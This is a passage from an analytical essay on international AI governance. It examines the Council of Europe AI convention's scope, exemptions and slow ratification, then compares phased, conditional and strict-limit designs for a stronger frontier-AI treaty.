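Negotiators argued longest over private companies. The Americans would accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies acting on their behalf, partly because Congress had not yet decided how to regulate other companies. In the text reproduced by Lagen.nu, a Swedish legal site, each party "shall apply" the convention to both groups. For other private activity, a party need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and must declare how it will do so.

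The Dutch government's treaty record, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Overheid.nl), lists three parties or signatories that have declared how they will deal with private companies. Norway will apply the convention's duties to them, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures". The choice is especially important for frontier AI, because private companies build nearly all of the most capable models.

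The companies themselves don't seem to have been worried. Hoxtell found that their attendance at the full negotiating sessions dropped considerably after a consolidated draft appeared in July 2023. They had realised early on that the treaty would place no new direct duties on them.

The Americans wanted the stronger rule on national security because they thought a treaty covering it would keep out countries such as China, which would have to accept limits on their security services to join. EU governments insisted that security was a national matter and gave the Commission no mandate to negotiate on it. The final text exempts national security activities, on the understanding that states conduct them in line with international law.

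The United States signed the treaty because of the compromise on companies but will probably not ratify it. GPPi's *Anchoring Global AI Governance* (2026) describes ratification as highly unlikely under President Trump. The negotiators weakened the text partly for a country that may never be bound by it, although other states had wanted the same flexibility and may still join.

The convention requires governments to assess the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Authorities must also be able to ban particular uses. Hoxtell's account of its main duties includes no compute threshold or duty to warn another government about an incident.

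### Two years on, one ratification

A signature shows support for a treaty, but only ratification makes a government a full party. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June 2026, including every G7 member, with France, Germany and Italy counted as represented by the EU. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, and on 23 October Overheid.nl still listed no other ratification.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification is one of the five, but the EU is not a member, so four more parties have to ratify, including at least three members. No EU country has signed separately. Unless one does, those three will have to come from the fifteen non-EU members that have signed, which include Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and Britain.

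The Hungarian article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (Portfolio, 2026) cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments improve their reputations by signing, without having to change much at home. Signing still has some legal effect, because the general law of treaties forbids signatories from defeating a treaty's object and purpose before they ratify.

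Jimoh gives two reasons for the delay. The first is that parliaments and ministries are slow, from which we can infer little about this treaty in particular. The second is that governments may be wary of the conference of the parties, because it could gradually develop common expectations that narrow their choices. If that is why they hesitate, they must think the convention has some force.

The EU's ratification is weak evidence that the treaty requires much of its parties. The EU had the least to change of any signatory, because it already had a detailed law it could use to comply.

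#### What the follow-up body could add

Once the convention is in force, its conference of the parties will oversee how governments carry it out and discuss how to interpret it. The conference may also adopt amendments or protocols. ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* (2024) notes that parties will not have a dedicated organisation to support them.

The first parties will have unusual influence because they will write the conference's rules. They could require detailed national reports and publish assessments of them. This would make it easier to see who complies but might discourage others from joining. GPPi wants the EU to argue for published reports and a review of each country's performance.

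A later protocol could require parties to notify each other of serious AI incidents. The EU would have reports to share, because its law already requires developers to submit them. But if the first five parties are the EU and four of its neighbours, the protocol would cover few frontier developers directly. Negotiators would also have to decide whether to keep the national security exemption, which could exclude some of the most dangerous incidents.

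China did not take part in the negotiations. Hoxtell describes the convention as open to any state, but Villalobos and Maas point out that outsiders need the unanimous consent of the existing parties to join. A single early member could therefore block China's entry.

### Two views of a weak treaty

A treaty can lead to useful work before it has much legal force. The Council of Europe has developed HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In June 2025 it ran a training course on the method for 100 participants from 30 countries. Hoxtell reports that smaller member states have already used the Council's help, and countries can use HUDERIA without signing the convention.

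A treaty also gives governments a way to return to neglected subjects. The Seoul promise on risk thresholds disappeared when new hosts changed the focus of the summits. A treaty's conference of the parties can neglect a subject too, but it has a secretariat, a record of what governments agreed, and members that can put the subject back on the agenda.

The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, which supporters often cite, is a poor precedent for starting with a weak treaty, because its parties had to make specific acts crimes from the beginning. That makes it closer to the hybrid that Villalobos and Maas prefer. The convention has spread well beyond Europe, which shows that a regional treaty can grow, although India has stayed out, partly because it had no role in the negotiations.

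But a weak treaty also takes up time that governments could have spent on a better one. The Council of Europe took nearly five years to go from its first AI committee to an adopted text. Exemptions can also spread to later treaties, because negotiators often copy old wording to avoid reopening an argument. Villalobos and Maas warn that a framework convention could create an illusion of comprehensive regulation and crowd out better solutions.

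There is a little evidence against that last fear so far. In autumn 2026 the European Parliament voted by 405 to 133 for a resolution that included a call for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The EU is the only party to have ratified the convention, and its politicians evidently did not think the matter was settled. However, the Parliament does not negotiate treaties, and it had already passed the AI Act, so it may have wanted more regulation with or without a convention.

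The two views lead to different expectations about what governments will do next.

| What to watch | If the weak treaty helps | If it hinders |
|---|---|---|
| First rules of the conference | Outsiders can read and check national reports | Governments report on themselves and nobody checks |
| Calls for a safety protocol | Parties use the conference to draft it | Parties cite the convention as a reason not to negotiate |
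| National law | Countries pass new AI laws in order to comply | Countries point to old laws and drop plans for new ones |
| Exemptions | Later agreements narrow them | Later agreements copy them |
| Officials' time | The same experts move on to the next agreement | Ministries turn down other talks for lack of staff |

Comparing each party with its own earlier plans, and with similar countries that stayed outside, would test the convention's effect better than checking whether parties regulate AI more strictly than other countries. Governments that favour regulation are more likely to join, so parties might be stricter anyway. If parties moved at the same speed as they had planned and as similar countries outside did, the convention probably made no difference. So far, the EU fits that possibility best, because its law came before the convention.

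### Clauses that affect the next round

Governments can make a second agreement more likely through the way they write the first.

Villalobos and Maas propose that a treaty list the protocols its parties must negotiate, perhaps with a deadline for each. The parties would not have to reach agreement, but any government that wanted to drop a subject would have to do so openly.

The right interval between revisions depends on how fast a rule goes out of date. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a compute limit left unchanged for five years will allow models that would have needed 243 times as much compute when the limit was set. A five-year cycle like the one for climate pledges would therefore be much too slow for a compute limit, though it might suit a general duty to assess risks.

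Scher and colleagues want their limits to last until AI development can continue without catastrophic risk, with no fixed end date. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, required its parties to decide after 25 years in force whether to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent. States without nuclear weapons won promises of stronger reviews and further disarmament, but lost the chance to use another expiry date as leverage.

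An expiry date changes who benefits from deadlock. A government that dislikes a permanent compute limit has to persuade the others to change it, but if the limit expires after five years, that government only has to refuse to renew it. When a notification rule is weak, expiry could instead help parties that want a stronger one, provided every party values the existing rule enough to bargain over its replacement.

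Miotti's draft treaty includes a technical agency that could adjust compute thresholds. Negotiators could let such an agency lower a threshold by itself but require a vote of governments to raise one. That would suit anyone who thinks setting a threshold too high is worse than setting it too low. Governments with large AI companies would probably want the opposite rule, or a veto.

The Council of Europe's rule for entry into force depends on the number of countries, regardless of how much AI they develop. Scher and colleagues instead start with a coalition led by the United States and China. A treaty could also base its rule on computing power. The table uses the UN panel's shares for the largest AI supercomputers: 75 percent for the United States, 15 percent for China and 10 percent for everyone else.

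| Share of computing power needed | Can it start without the US? | Can it start without China? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes, with China and half of the rest | Yes |
| 67% | No | Yes, with the US alone |
| 90% | No | No |

With a 90 percent threshold for entry into force, neither the United States nor China would be bound before the other, but either could block the treaty. With a 67 percent threshold, China could not block it, and the United States might have to limit its companies while China stayed out. The higher threshold better protects a government from being bound alone, but it also makes the treaty more likely never to take effect.

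Some governments may need an incentive to join. Villalobos and Maas suggest making access to members' markets depend on meeting international standards for managing AI risk. This could affect companies even in countries that never sign.

Villalobos and Maas think an AI convention should let an institution verify compliance from the start. They also think governments that will not accept a full system should create a basic one that the conference of the parties can extend without a new protocol. A system for chips could begin with a register of new sales, then add visits to declared data centres and later searches for undeclared ones.

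The power to extend checks would spare governments another long round of ratification, but some governments would fear that inspectors will gain access to sites they never agreed to open. Listing the possible stages in the treaty, with a separate vote before each one, would reduce that fear. Even so, a government might block the later votes once the others had committed.

### Three routes to a stronger agreement

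AI treaty proposals differ on how strict the first agreement should be. Belfield would build institutions in phases, Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, and Scher and colleagues want a strict limit from the start.

| | Phased institutions | Conditional treaty | Strict first agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | National rules on frontier AI | Audits of models above a compute threshold | A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP |
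| Next step | An international agency, then controls on chip exports | A pause if the risks are unacceptable | Looser limits once development is safe |
| Reason for starting there | Some national rules already exist | Governments need not agree now on how likely the danger is | A limit that is too high could be disastrous |
| Main objection | Later phases may never come | Governments may dispute the evidence when it matters most | Governments are unwilling to sign |

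#### Phased institutions

Under Belfield's plan, an international agency would monitor national rules on frontier AI and help make them consistent. States could then agree that only countries whose rules the agency has certified may import advanced chips. A government would have a practical reason to accept inspection, because it would need the chips.

The plan requires little at first and builds on what governments have already done. But governments can reverse first-phase steps, as President Trump did when he revoked the American reporting threshold. The reward is also less attractive to China, which already faces American export controls and makes some of its own chips. Beijing might see the agency as a way to make those controls permanent.

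#### A conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose mandatory audits for models above a compute threshold, covering the models, information security and company governance. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

A treaty that requires a pause only if audits justify one can attract governments that disagree about the danger. Suppose each of two governments would lose 50 units of value from a pause. One thinks there is a 10 percent chance that audits will ever justify a pause, and the other thinks there is a 60 percent chance. Their expected losses are 5 and 30. If each values the agreement at 35, both will sign, although neither would accept an immediate pause.

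If an audit finds a serious risk, the sceptical government faces the full cost of 50. It may change its mind if it trusts the evidence, but it has a strong reason to challenge the test or leave the treaty. The existing testing network could not easily settle such a dispute, since it has no agreed way to interpret results and China is not a member. Convincing evidence may also arrive too late for safeguards to work, as the UN panel warned.

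Governments could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on the tests, the pass marks and who judges the results. That would mean doing much of the work on risk thresholds that ministers promised at Seoul and never finished.

#### A strict limit first

Scher and colleagues start with a strict limit because a first limit that is too high may allow someone to build a system that nobody can control, and no later agreement could correct that.

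A strict limit would be hard to adopt and also hard to relax. The parties would have to agree that a larger model was safe, and the country with the best developers would usually gain most from a higher limit. Its rivals could delay the change for that reason alone, and a country that thought its rivals were doing this might leave the treaty.

The more immediate objection to starting with a strict treaty is political. Scher and colleagues would begin with transparency measures, so even this approach probably needs some weaker agreements first.

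The three routes could therefore share their first steps, such as registering chips and allowing visits to declared data centres. They differ more in what would remain if the next step failed. Belfield's plan would leave national rules in place, and the conditional treaty would leave regular audits. If governments never agreed the strict limit, they would still have the early transparency measures, but those would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model.
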